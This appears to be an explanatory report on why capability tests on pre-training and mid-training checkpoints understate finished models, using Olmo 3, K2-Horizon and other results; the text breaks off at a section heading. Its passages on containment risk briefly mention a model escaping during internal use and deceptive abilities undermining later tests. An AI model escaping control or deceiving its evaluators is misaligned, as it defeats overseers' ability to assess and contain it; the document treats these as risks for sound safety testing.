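# Why Tests on Unfinished AI Models Understate the Finished Model

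## What is an unfinished model, and why test it before it is finished?

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which takes weeks or months and has several stages. During training, they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it, even if the developer doesn't consider the model finished.

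The companies that build the most capable models test them for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Much of this testing happens close to release, but some happens earlier, on checkpoints, and those results are hard to interpret. A checkpoint usually scores far below the finished model, in part because it lacks the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. A low score may mean that the ability is absent, that it is present but does not show yet, or that the remaining training will add it.

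### From random weights to product

Few developers publish their intermediate checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, releases them for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of training and how long it took. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, which start as random numbers, so its first output is noise.

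In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. A checkpoint from this stage can only continue a text. If a tester types in a question, the checkpoint may well produce more questions, because questions often come in lists. To get an answer, the tester has to write a text that the answer would naturally continue, such as several solved problems followed by an unsolved one.

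Mid-training is the last stretch of the same text prediction, on better and more specialised data. For Olmo 3, this data included mathematics, code, instructions and written-out reasoning. The learning rate usually falls, so each adjustment to the weights gets smaller. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any intermediate phase that is shorter than pre-training and longer than the fine-tuning after it. The model at the end of mid-training is called the base model.

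Every later change to the weights counts as post-training. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through three rounds of it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems and an automatic check marks each attempt, for example by running a software test or comparing the result with a known numerical answer. The training then reinforces whatever led to success.

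| Stage | Material | Time for Olmo 3 32B | What a tester can ask of a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | about 45 days | Continue a text |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two parallel runs | about 1.5 days | Continue a text, including one laid out as questions and answers |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, with many long documents | about 1 day | The same, over much longer texts |
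| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with worked answers | about 2 days | Follow an instruction |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 18 hours of computing, spread over several days | Follow an instruction |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly problems with checkable answers | about 5 days | Work through a hard problem at length |

The final component is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps without changing its weights. A scaffold for programming typically passes the model's commands to a terminal and returns the output, repeating this for dozens of turns.

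The order of the stages varies. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a model with 375 billion weights that went through RL before its last round of SFT. The team trained five specialist copies by RL, merged them, and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations. The mid-training data had also included records of software agents at work. A "base model" trained this way has already seen plenty of instructions and tool use, so the name of a stage is a poor guide to what a checkpoint can do.

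### What a tester can get out of a checkpoint

*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested one model at five stages of pre-training and mid-training, without changing its weights for the test. Each checkpoint received the log of a programming session already three steps in and continued the text by writing the next thought and command. Software ran the command and added the output to the log. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in public software projects, with tests that show whether a fix works.

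After general pre-training, about 80% of the model's tool calls were valid. After the next stage, which used a falling learning rate and some instruction data, 97% were valid, but the model fixed only 10% of the bugs. The share of bugs fixed rose most in the third stage, to 27%, when records of agent sessions and longer texts were added. Because both were added at once, their effects cannot be separated. The last checkpoint fixed just under 31%.

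The same kind of checkpoint can look much weaker. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models in ordinary scaffolds score near zero on such tasks, even with many attempts, because they fail to produce well-formed tool calls. Qin and colleagues got their higher scores by changing the format, adding a hint when the model got stuck, and starting each session with steps from an instruction-tuned model. Those steps may have pointed to useful files. Work done to make a model show the most it can do in a test is called elicitation. Some of it comes close to helping the model with the task, and a tester has to decide how much to allow.

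Two measures come up constantly in work on checkpoints. The first is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that a model tries three tasks four times each, and solves the first every time, the second once and the third never. Its pass@1 is the average success rate, (100% + 25% + 0%) / 3, or about 42%. Its pass@4 is two tasks out of three, or 67%. When a tester has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is

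1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, one base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@8 of 24.20%, and there was no task that it solved in all eight runs. For a safety test the higher figure can matter more, since a person who can check the results and afford eight tries needs only one success.

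The second measure is bits per byte (BPB), for which the model need not solve anything. The tester takes a text, such as a correct answer, and computes how surprising the model finds it:

BPB = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it),

where B is the length of the text in bytes and the sum runs over its tokens. Take the answer "Paris", five bytes long, and assume that it is a single token. If a checkpoint gives it a probability of 1/32, the surprise is 5 bits and the BPB is 1.0. If a later checkpoint gives it 1/2, the surprise is 1 bit and the BPB is 0.2. Lower is better. Ettinger and colleagues use BPB for small models whose scores on the actual tasks are no better than chance, because it moves long before the model starts to get answers right. It has an obvious weakness, which Yu and colleagues point out: two pieces of code that differ by one character can have nearly the same BPB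 although only one of them works.

### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and if-then commitments

A dangerous-capability evaluation applies such methods to abilities that could cause serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, describes three common approaches. A developer can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. It can test for one skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory procedures. Or it can simulate much of an attack, with one group of novices using the model and another working without it. The benchmark comparison takes days, so a developer can repeat it during training. A bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Simulations are so expensive that a developer may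 not manage one for every model, let alone every checkpoint.

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards, typically because the risk without them would be intolerable. An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to take specified steps, or stop, if a model reaches that level.

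Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first version of a policy since replaced, committed the company to act on warnings from tests during training. One of its thresholds was early signs of an ability to replicate autonomously, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. After a warning, Anthropic would switch on the security measures for the next level before training continued, or, if they were not ready, pause training and study the model more closely. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights at once and consider deleting them.

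An evaluation trigger is the event or test result that sets off such a response. Anthropic set its triggers somewhat below the thresholds, leaving a safety buffer, because a model keeps improving while people are still testing it.

### Latent and finished capability

Evaluators may test a checkpoint to estimate either its latent capability or its finished capability. Latent capability is what the checkpoint could do now with good elicitation, and finished capability is what the model will do after all remaining training and scaffolding.

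In 2023, Anthropic came close to a working definition of latent capability. Its threshold covered any model that could do the dangerous thing immediately or after further post-training that cost less than 1% of the total training cost. Post-training here included scaffolding, tools and better prompts. One percent is small compared with the further training developers give their own models. The Allen Institute used a cluster of 1,024 processors for about 56 days to produce the first Olmo 3 reasoning model. It then continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 processors, which alone took about 8% as much processor time as everything before it.

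Finished capability is also hard to define, because one checkpoint can become several different finished models, and training can continue after release. The institute used one Olmo 3 base to make a reasoning model, a chat model that gives short answers, and a set of experimental models whose only further training was RL. One of these improved again when its RL run resumed after release.

A test can accurately measure an unfinished model's latent capability without predicting the finished model's capability. The largest *K2-Horizon* model passed 37.8% of its attempts at a set of command-line tasks after mid-training and 70.2% at release. One change was that the released model waited when a terminal stopped responding, while the earlier checkpoint often sent the same interrupt commands repeatedly. The terminal sessions in the last part of the model's mid-training data contained 446 turns where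 nothing new had appeared on the screen, and the agent waited in none of them. In the sessions for the final fine-tuning, it waited in 70% of such turns. A good tester might have raised the earlier checkpoint's score, perhaps by telling it to wait, and the higher score would have been a fair estimate of latent capability. But it would not have predicted the 70.2%, which depended on data the model had not yet been trained on.

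The capability a developer needs to know depends on the decision. To secure the weights today, the developer needs to know at least the model's latent capability, and must also account for any further training a thief could afford. A release decision depends on finished capability. To decide whether to continue a run, the developer needs to know the model's current capability and how much it may improve before the next test.

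### Why not wait for the finished model?

A distinction in Anthropic's 2023 policy explains most of the case for early testing. Deployment risks arise when customers or the company's own staff use a model, while containment risks arise from merely having it. Anthropic's examples of containment risks were a stolen model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction and a model that escapes on its own during internal use. Measures against deployment risks determined when the company could release a model, and measures against containment risks determined when it could start or continue training one.

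A thief who copies a checkpoint from a company's servers before launch can finish the training privately. Anthropic acknowledged that a thief could almost certainly remove the model's trained refusals by fine-tuning within the same 1% of training cost, so its standard applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage, including after pre-training and before any safety training. If a company tests only at the end, the dangerous weights may already have spent weeks under security meant for a weaker model.

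Companies also start using a model internally before they release it. During RL, the *K2-Horizon* specialists, which were unfinished by any definition, acted in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and used search engines. The Frontier Model Forum singles out autonomous abilities as a reason to test early because they might lead a model to act unexpectedly even in a controlled setting. It also names deceptive abilities, which could undermine later tests.

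Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic wanted security for its next level that would stop most non-state attackers from stealing the weights and make theft expensive even for states, and it expected this to take substantial effort, investment and planning. No company can do that in the few days between a worrying result and a launch date. An early warning lets the security team start sooner, and evidence from earlier in development may reduce the testing left for the end.

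Stopping late is also expensive. Pre-training took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, so a developer that waits until after post-training to test has already spent nearly all of the money, and the pressure to go ahead is presumably strongest then. Anthropic promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The reasons for testing early apply more to some dangers than to others. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires a widely available model, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it reasonable to address that risk closer to release. The case for early tests is strongest for harms that can happen without a release, such as theft of the model by a capable state or unexpected actions by the model itself. Developers most need reliable results from a checkpoint for these harms, but the Forum concedes that a benchmark run before fine-tuning may provide little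 information.

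## How far do finished models outscore their own base checkpoints?

A base model can score zero on long programming tasks even when its finished version solves most of them. Yu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared six base models with their finished versions on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each base model received a bug description and an ordinary scaffold. Unlike the checkpoints that Qin and colleagues tested, the base models had no earlier steps of a session to continue. All scores are pass@1.

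| Model | Base model | Finished model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0% | 80.6% | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0% | 79.0% | 79.0 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 0.0% | 70.7% | 70.7 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 69.2% | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.0% | 60.5% | 60.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.0% | 38.8% | 38.8 |

Despite the five zeros, these models can program. All six, and four more base models in the same study, scored between 67% and 86% on MBPP, a benchmark that asks for short Python functions. They fail at the tool calls. When asked for a command, a base model may instead continue writing the log and make up the output from its tools. When Yu and colleagues supplied the earlier part of a successful session, the same models completed many of the repairs.

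The exception is Qwen, which fixed a fifth of the bugs unaided. Yu and colleagues think familiarity with the format of agent sessions is a more plausible explanation than better programming. They did not test this, but it fits their other results. The finished Qwen came only fourth of the six, and both DeepSeek base models did better than Qwen's when all started from partly completed sessions. A base model whose mid-training included agent sessions, as K2-Horizon's did, has an advantage in a scaffold, so its score depends partly on when the developer added such data.

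Of the six base models, only Qwen scored above zero, so the base scores can't rank the other five, which include both the weakest and the strongest finished models. The rank correlation between base and finished scores, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, was about −0.13, though the minus sign means little with only six models. MBPP was hardly more useful, even though every base model scored above zero on it. Across the ten models, its rank correlation with the finished bug-fixing scores was 0.09. Only 19 points separated the best base model from the worst on MBPP, while the finished models were more than 40 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

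The finished models' scores aren't strictly comparable either. Yu and colleagues used published results where they could, and each company uses its own post-training and scaffold (the software around the model), so part of any difference may come from a better scaffold. The ranking of the finished models is probably right, at least for Qwen, Nemotron-Super and Nemotron-Nano, which ranked in the same order when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned all three with one recipe.

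A fault in the test can also cause a score of zero. In another experiment in the same study, an overloaded server dropped requests, the software counted them as failed attempts, and one model scored zero. On a re-run without dropped requests, the model scored 34.7%.

### One model, stage by stage

Finding out which stage of training closes the gap requires scores from every stage, which Ettinger and colleagues published for Olmo 3. During mid-training, the 32-billion-weight model's average on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4% to 69.7%, and its average on programming benchmarks rose from 29.8% to 39.7%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose from 71.7% to 76.9%.

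Some of the gain in mathematics required no further training. The team merged the weights of two mid-training runs, which had scored 66.8% and 65.4%, to produce the model that scored 69.7%. Although later checkpoints are usually better, the next stage, which taught the model to handle longer texts, lowered the mathematics average to 61.4%.

The effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is harder to measure. The team tested the post-trained versions differently from the base model, giving them no solved examples and letting them write up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning and answer. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the base model scored 42.9%, the chat version 74.4% after SFT, and the reasoning version 95.6% after SFT. An unknown part of those gains comes from the change in set-up.

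The set-up stays the same from SFT onwards, so the scores within each version are directly comparable. All figures are percentages for the 32-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Chat: SFT | Chat: preference training | Chat: RL | Reasoning: SFT | Reasoning: preference training | Reasoning: RL | Reasoning: longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
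| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (little-known facts) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

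After SFT, the chat version's AIME 2025 score was a seventh of its final score, and most of the later gain came from RL. The reasoning version already scored 66.2% after SFT because its training examples contained long worked solutions from other reasoning models, and RL added much less to its score. The two SFT checkpoints scored 58 points apart, even though they were built on the same base.

Preference training raised Olmo 3's scores on hard problems, though it has a reputation as a way to make models more agreeable. Ettinger and colleagues found that more SFT on solutions from another model, Qwen3 32B, made the reasoning version worse. They then paired each of those solutions with a much poorer one and trained the model to prefer the better of the two, which raised its LiveCodeBench score by six points.

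The last column comes from the RL run that the team resumed after the first release. The run went from 750 to 2,300 training steps, and the IFBench score rose by another 20 points. The team stopped because it ran out of computing power, and noted that the scores had not levelled off.

### A few points in an exam, everything in a long task

Olmo 3's MMLU score rose from 71.7% at the end of pre-training to 86.4% at the end of the longest RL run. Mid-training and all of post-training together added less than 15 points, including any effect from the change of set-up. A tester using the checkpoint from the end of pre-training would have seen about five-sixths of the final score. On AIME 2025, a tester using the chat version's SFT checkpoint would have seen a seventh of the final score, and on SWE-bench Verified, a tester running the DeepSeek base models in an ordinary scaffold would have seen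 none of it.

Task length is a large part of the explanation. A multiple-choice question requires a one-letter answer, and a model that guesses among four options gets about a quarter of the questions right. A contest problem requires pages of correct reasoning. A software repair takes many turns, and a format error in any of them can end the attempt.

The Olmo 3 chat version had learned most of what it would learn about calling functions by the end of SFT. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values, it scored 57% after SFT and 58.8% after RL. It improved more at using tools to complete a task. On questions about scientific papers, with a search tool available, its score rose from 47.6% to 55.6%. Ettinger and colleagues did not run either test on the base model, so the gain from the base model to the end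 of SFT is unknown.

None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous ability. If the pattern carries over, a base model's score on a multiple-choice virology test would be fairly close to the finished model's, but a base model could score zero on an exercise in breaking into a simulated network and still succeed once finished. The virology test is also less informative about harm, because building a weapon takes more than correct exam answers.

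### Skills that get worse

Post-training lowers some scores. On PopQA, which asks for facts about little-known subjects, RL lowered the scores of both larger Olmo 3 versions and both smaller versions with 7 billion weights. The drops ranged from 1 to 6.6 points. Ettinger and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark vary by about 0.16 points between repeated runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Scores on AlpacaEval, where an automated judge rates ordinary chat answers, also fell during RL for both larger versions, by 9.9 points for the chat model and 4.4 for the reasoning model.

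Losses are much larger in one programming skill. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven programming models from two families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. In one group of tests, called infilling, the model gets the code before and after a gap and has to write the missing piece. In the other, called guided completion, it continues a program from a description of what the next part should do.

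The tuned version had a lower headline score than the base version in 18 of 21 comparisons on infilling and a higher one in all 14 on guided completion. The 14-billion-weight Qwen model fell from 73.3% to 54.9% on one infilling benchmark but rose from 36.1% to 63.6% on one guided completion benchmark. The largest DeepSeek model fell the most, from 64.3% to 11.0% on SAFIM, a set of 17,720 infilling problems in four programming languages. Its base version solved 9,744 of these problems that the tuned version failed, and failed only 238 that the tuned version solved.

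The count of 18 needs a caveat. For the two smaller DeepSeek models on HumanEval Infilling, the smallest of the three infilling benchmarks, the problem-by-problem results contradict the headline scores. The smallest model's score supposedly dropped from 62.0% to 24.1% after tuning, but the tuned version solved 103 problems that the base version missed, while the base version solved only 48 that the tuned version missed, so the two results can't both be right. The problem-by-problem results and headline scores do agree for SAFIM and for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model.

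Chang and colleagues also instruction-tuned a Qwen base model themselves and tested it at 12 points during the tuning. The model got better at following instructions and generally worse at infilling, though neither ability changed smoothly.

It is unclear how much ability the tuned models lost. They tend to write extra code or explanation around the missing piece, which can break a program even if the piece is correct. Chang and colleagues cleaned up the outputs before scoring them but could not guarantee they had caught every format error. So part of the apparent loss may be ability that the tuned models still have but the test failed to elicit. All seven models also date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently. Still, a developer can't treat a base model's score as a guaranteed minimum for the finished model on every skill.

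### Checkpoints from earlier in a run

Yu et al. and Chang et al. each compared finished models with final base models. A developer who tests during pre-training has an earlier checkpoint, and few scores for such checkpoints have been published.

Ettinger and colleagues collected scores for nine open models, their own and other groups', at successive checkpoints in pre-training and mid-training. Between the first checkpoint and the last, the mathematics average rose by 6 to 31 points and the MMLU score by 0.4 to 9 points. Every model gained more in mathematics than on MMLU. The first checkpoints came after at least 80% of the training text used before post-training, so the comparison leaves out most of each run.

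The smaller Olmo 3 model improved sharply in mathematics late in training. Its average score was 23.5% after 5.9 trillion tokens, and it rose to 59.8% after mid-training, which added 100 billion tokens, less than 2% more text. A developer extrapolating from the model's progress before mid-training would have had little reason to expect that gain.

There is even less evidence on earlier checkpoints for agentic work. Qin and colleagues saw large gains before any post-training, but only with a test adapted to base models. In an ordinary scaffold, all of their checkpoints might have scored close to zero, hiding the gains.

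## Why does a base checkpoint score below what it can do?

A base checkpoint can score low for at least six reasons. It may not follow the answer format, its weights may not have settled, or it may not have seen the most useful training data yet. It may also succeed only once in many attempts, not reason at length, or lack a scaffold. A tester can compensate for most of these, but not for training data the model hasn't seen.

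### The wrong format

Multiple-choice questions show this problem clearly because a tester can score them in two ways. The tester can print a letter beside each option and check which letter the model assigns the highest probability, or leave out the list and check which option's full text the model assigns the highest probability after the question. *Fine-Tune on the Format First* (Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin, 2025) reports both scores for OLMo-1B, an older base model with about a billion weights. All figures are percentages.

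| Test | Guessing | By letter | By letter, after three solved examples | By text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyColors (synthetic, four options) | 25.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 97.0 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.0 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 58.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50.0 | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25.0 | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.5 |

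CopyColors uses trivial questions to isolate the effect of the answer format. The model got nearly all of them right when answering with an option's text, but did little better than guessing when answering with its letter. To give the right letter, a model has to pick an option, find the letter beside it and output that letter, a skill that researchers call symbol binding. Models learn this only some way into pre-training, and until then they often favour one letter whatever the question is. Three solved examples didn't help in this test.

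Scoring by text has its own problem, called surface form competition. If the right option is "physician", the model may put most of its probability on "doctor", which isn't an option, and a wrong but common word may then score higher than "physician". On OpenBookQA, the model did worse than random guessing when scored by text.

A larger model may do well on exams and still fail at tool calls. A tool call has to name a function and fill in its values in an exact syntax, and the software rejects it if a bracket is missing. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the base version of an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights scored 86% on MMLU. That base model was one of the five that fixed no bugs in an ordinary scaffold.

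When Yu and colleagues started base models just before the step that had fixed the bug, the best model solved 83.7% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. That figure overstates what that model could do from the beginning, because a stronger model had already done the earlier work.

Supervised fine-tuning normally closes this part of the gap. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), this stage teaches a fluent base model to produce a final answer and call tools.

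### Weights that have not settled

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, on average. The learning rate sets the size of each step. Each batch is a small sample of the data, so every step is partly noise, and at a high learning rate the weights keep jumping around nearby values that would give a lower loss. Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate quickly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end.

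Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, picture the loss as a valley with a river at the bottom. A high learning rate carries the weights downstream quickly but bounces them from one hillside to the other. When the rate falls, they settle near the river. In a simplified version of this picture, the expected loss is approximately

loss on the river + (d − 1)ησ²/2,

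where d is the number of weights, η is the learning rate and σ² is the variance of the noise in each direction across the valley. Long training lowers the first term. The second is proportional to the learning rate, so a short decay removes most of it. A checkpoint from the constant phase has made more progress than its loss suggests.

To test the valley picture, Wen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model at a constant learning rate, took the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss along a straight line between them. The loss dipped in the middle, as height does on a walk from one hillside to the other. When they lowered the learning rate over the same stretch of training, the loss fell smoothly from one checkpoint to the next. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) reports supporting evidence from another language model and an image network. The valley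 is still a conjecture about real models, but it is a useful one.

In *IMU-1* (2026), a small model's training loss was 3.188 at a constant learning rate and 3.125 when the rate fell over the last 20% of the run. This 2% drop means the model gave the right token about 6% more probability on average. The measurement is noisy, though, and a run with the decay over the last 10% ended at 3.234, worse than with no decay. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), the benefit of a longer decay levelled off at about 20% of the steps, and in one longer run 5% was nearly enough.

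A developer can also estimate the drop without a decay run. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fit the loss with

L = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂.

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, and S₂ grows as the learning rate falls. The other letters are constants. Tissue and Wang fit them to one or two training runs, then use them to predict the loss under other schedules.

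A small drop in loss can come with a visible jump in benchmark scores. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that copied its 8-billion-weight model at several points in the run and lowered the learning rate on each copy while the main run continued. These decays ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and scores rose quickly after each one began. The copies trained on the same data mixture as the main run, so better data can't explain the rise. After 10 trillion tokens, the final decay again raised scores sharply, especially on school mathematics and on reasoning tasks with written-out steps.

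The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over almost the whole run. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run also understates the model, because the rate is still high. However, the loss does not drop suddenly at the end of the run, and *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the improvement slows there. A tester who compares two checkpoints needs to know which schedule each one was trained on and how far through that schedule it was.

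### Averaging checkpoints instead

Averaging the weights over several recent checkpoints can settle them with less compute than decay. In a toy valley, the loss is 20 + 4x² − y, where x is the distance from the river and y is the distance downstream. A checkpoint at x = 1, y = 10 has a loss of 14, and a later one across the river at x = −1, y = 12 has a loss of 12. Their average is on the river at x = 0, y = 11, with a loss of 9. A perfect decay from the later checkpoint would end at x = 0, y = 12, with a loss of 8. The average has a slightly higher loss because it includes older weights.

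Averaging more checkpoints cancels more of their noise. *MaP* (2025) treats each checkpoint as an ideal model plus random noise. If the noise in N checkpoints is independent, averaging them divides its variance by N. Checkpoints saved close together share some of their noise, so the real reduction is smaller. *WSM* (2025) calculates how much weight to give each checkpoint so that the average imitates a particular decay schedule.

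In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), ByteDance researchers averaged checkpoints from the constant phase of two models. This raised scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 31.1% to 36.6% for the smaller model and from 54.3% to 61.6% for the larger. During the constant phase of Nemotron 3 Super, the best average scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint over twelve benchmarks. NVIDIA estimates that averaging saves up to 4 trillion tokens of separate decay runs, or about 16% of the computing for pre-training.

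It is less clear whether averaging can fully replace a decay. ByteDance trained two copies of a model for another 250 billion tokens, one at a constant learning rate and one with a decay. The averaged constant-rate checkpoints did better than the decayed model at first and about as well later. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* found that averaging still fell short of a decay, but it measured loss on a much smaller model, while ByteDance measured benchmark scores. Averaging can also hurt performance early in training, when the weights are still changing fast. At 204 billion tokens, ByteDance's averages of checkpoints spaced 16 or 32 billion tokens apart did worse than the latest checkpoint alone.

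Averaging checkpoints adds little once the learning rate has fully decayed. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying several averages at that point without finding a decisive improvement. Some developers still average as a last step, as in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), where the base model combines the last six checkpoints. A tester who compares a raw checkpoint with such a base model will mistake some of the benefit of averaging for progress in training.

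All of this amounts to a few points on most benchmarks. It cannot by itself explain a rise from zero to 80% on software repairs.

### The best data comes last

Developers often save their best data for the end of pre-training. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on 25 trillion tokens, switching after 20 trillion to a mixture with much more high-quality text. The learning rate began to fall at the same point. A checkpoint saved just before then has missed both changes, and its later improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes the same practice on a smaller scale, with 100 billion tokens of separate high-quality data for the decay phase. *MiniCPM* (2024) also mixed SFT examples into its decay-phase data.

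Even a tiny amount of data added late in training can raise scores. NVIDIA repeated the last 100 billion tokens of training for an earlier model, Nemotron 3 Nano, with about 0.2 billion tokens of new programming exercises mixed in. The exercises made up less than 0.001% of the model's training text, but its scores on three programming benchmarks rose by 1 or 2 points.

Training on long documents comes even later. Nemotron 3 Super trained on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens until a final phase of 51 billion tokens, most of it on sequences of about a million tokens. If an agent produces 1,000 tokens of commands and output per step, a 30-step session runs to 30,000 tokens. A checkpoint from before the final phase would have to work with a log several times longer than any sequence it was trained on.

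### Success that is real but rare

A checkpoint may be able to do something but seldom do it. Suppose that it solves a task in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is

1 − 0.98^64 ≈ 73%.

Later training may raise pass@1 from 2% to 60%, a thirtyfold improvement. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts would then rise from 73% to nearly 100%.

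The calculation holds for a single task or a set of equally hard tasks. An average of 2% over a whole benchmark is more ambiguous, because the model might always solve 2% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case pass@64 is also 2%. The tester needs the success rate on each task to tell the two cases apart.

A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. A model with a true success rate of 2% fails all 64 attempts 27% of the time, and a tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At a true rate of 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000.

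Base models can occasionally solve problems they usually fail. The Nemotron 3 Super base model solved 53% of the AIME 2024 competition problems at least once in 32 attempts. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 32 blind guesses would solve only about 3% of the problems. A user without the answer key might not know which of the 32 answers to trust. In a computer attack, though, success is often obvious because the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

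Yu and colleagues build on a related idea, the coverage principle, which holds that a promising base model already gives good responses a fair amount of probability, and post-training makes them common. Whether reinforcement learning also adds new abilities is a separate dispute.

### How small errors add up

Repeated attempts help much less when a task has many steps. If a task requires a valid action at each of 30 steps, and the model produces one with probability p, independently at each step, it completes the task with probability p³⁰. The last column assumes that the scaffold reports an invalid action and allows one retry with the same chance of success.

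| Valid actions per step | Whole task | Whole task with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.002% | 6% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 95% | 21% | 93% |
| 97% | 40% | 97% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 99.9% |

Raising a model's success rate per step from 95% to 99.5% raises its success rate on a whole 30-step task from 21% to 86%. On a chart of finished tasks, this can look like a sudden new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at something it could mostly do already. At 70% per step, even 64 attempts at the whole task have only a 0.14% chance of producing a success, so a tester who samples complete sessions will almost certainly see none.

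The 80% and 97% rows match the shares of valid tool calls in tests by Qin and colleagues. The checkpoint with 97% valid calls fixed only 10% of the bugs. A valid command can still be the wrong one, so the table gives an upper limit. Some errors also do more harm than others, and a model that gets one call wrong may be more likely to get the next one wrong too.

Compounding errors also make the other causes matter more. Learning-rate decay or checkpoint averaging that adds a point or two on short questions could make a much larger difference on a 30-step task, though none of these experiments measured that.

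### No extended reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes input for the next. They can try an approach, check it and start again. A base model has learned mostly from finished texts, which usually leave out the false starts, so it tends to give a short solution and stop. If it stops after 300 tokens, raising the token limit from 1,000 to 32,768 makes no difference.

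The two SFT checkpoints of Olmo 3 differ by 58 points on AIME 2025, which suggests how much longer reasoning can matter, though some of the gap may come from mathematics that the long worked solutions taught. Newer base models may also learn some of this reasoning before fine-tuning, since NVIDIA included reasoning data in the pre-training of Nemotron 3 Super.

A tester who gives a base checkpoint more time to reason may learn little about how the finished model will use that time. This seriously limits dangerous-capability tests, because finished models often benefit most from long reasoning on the hardest tasks.

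### No scaffold

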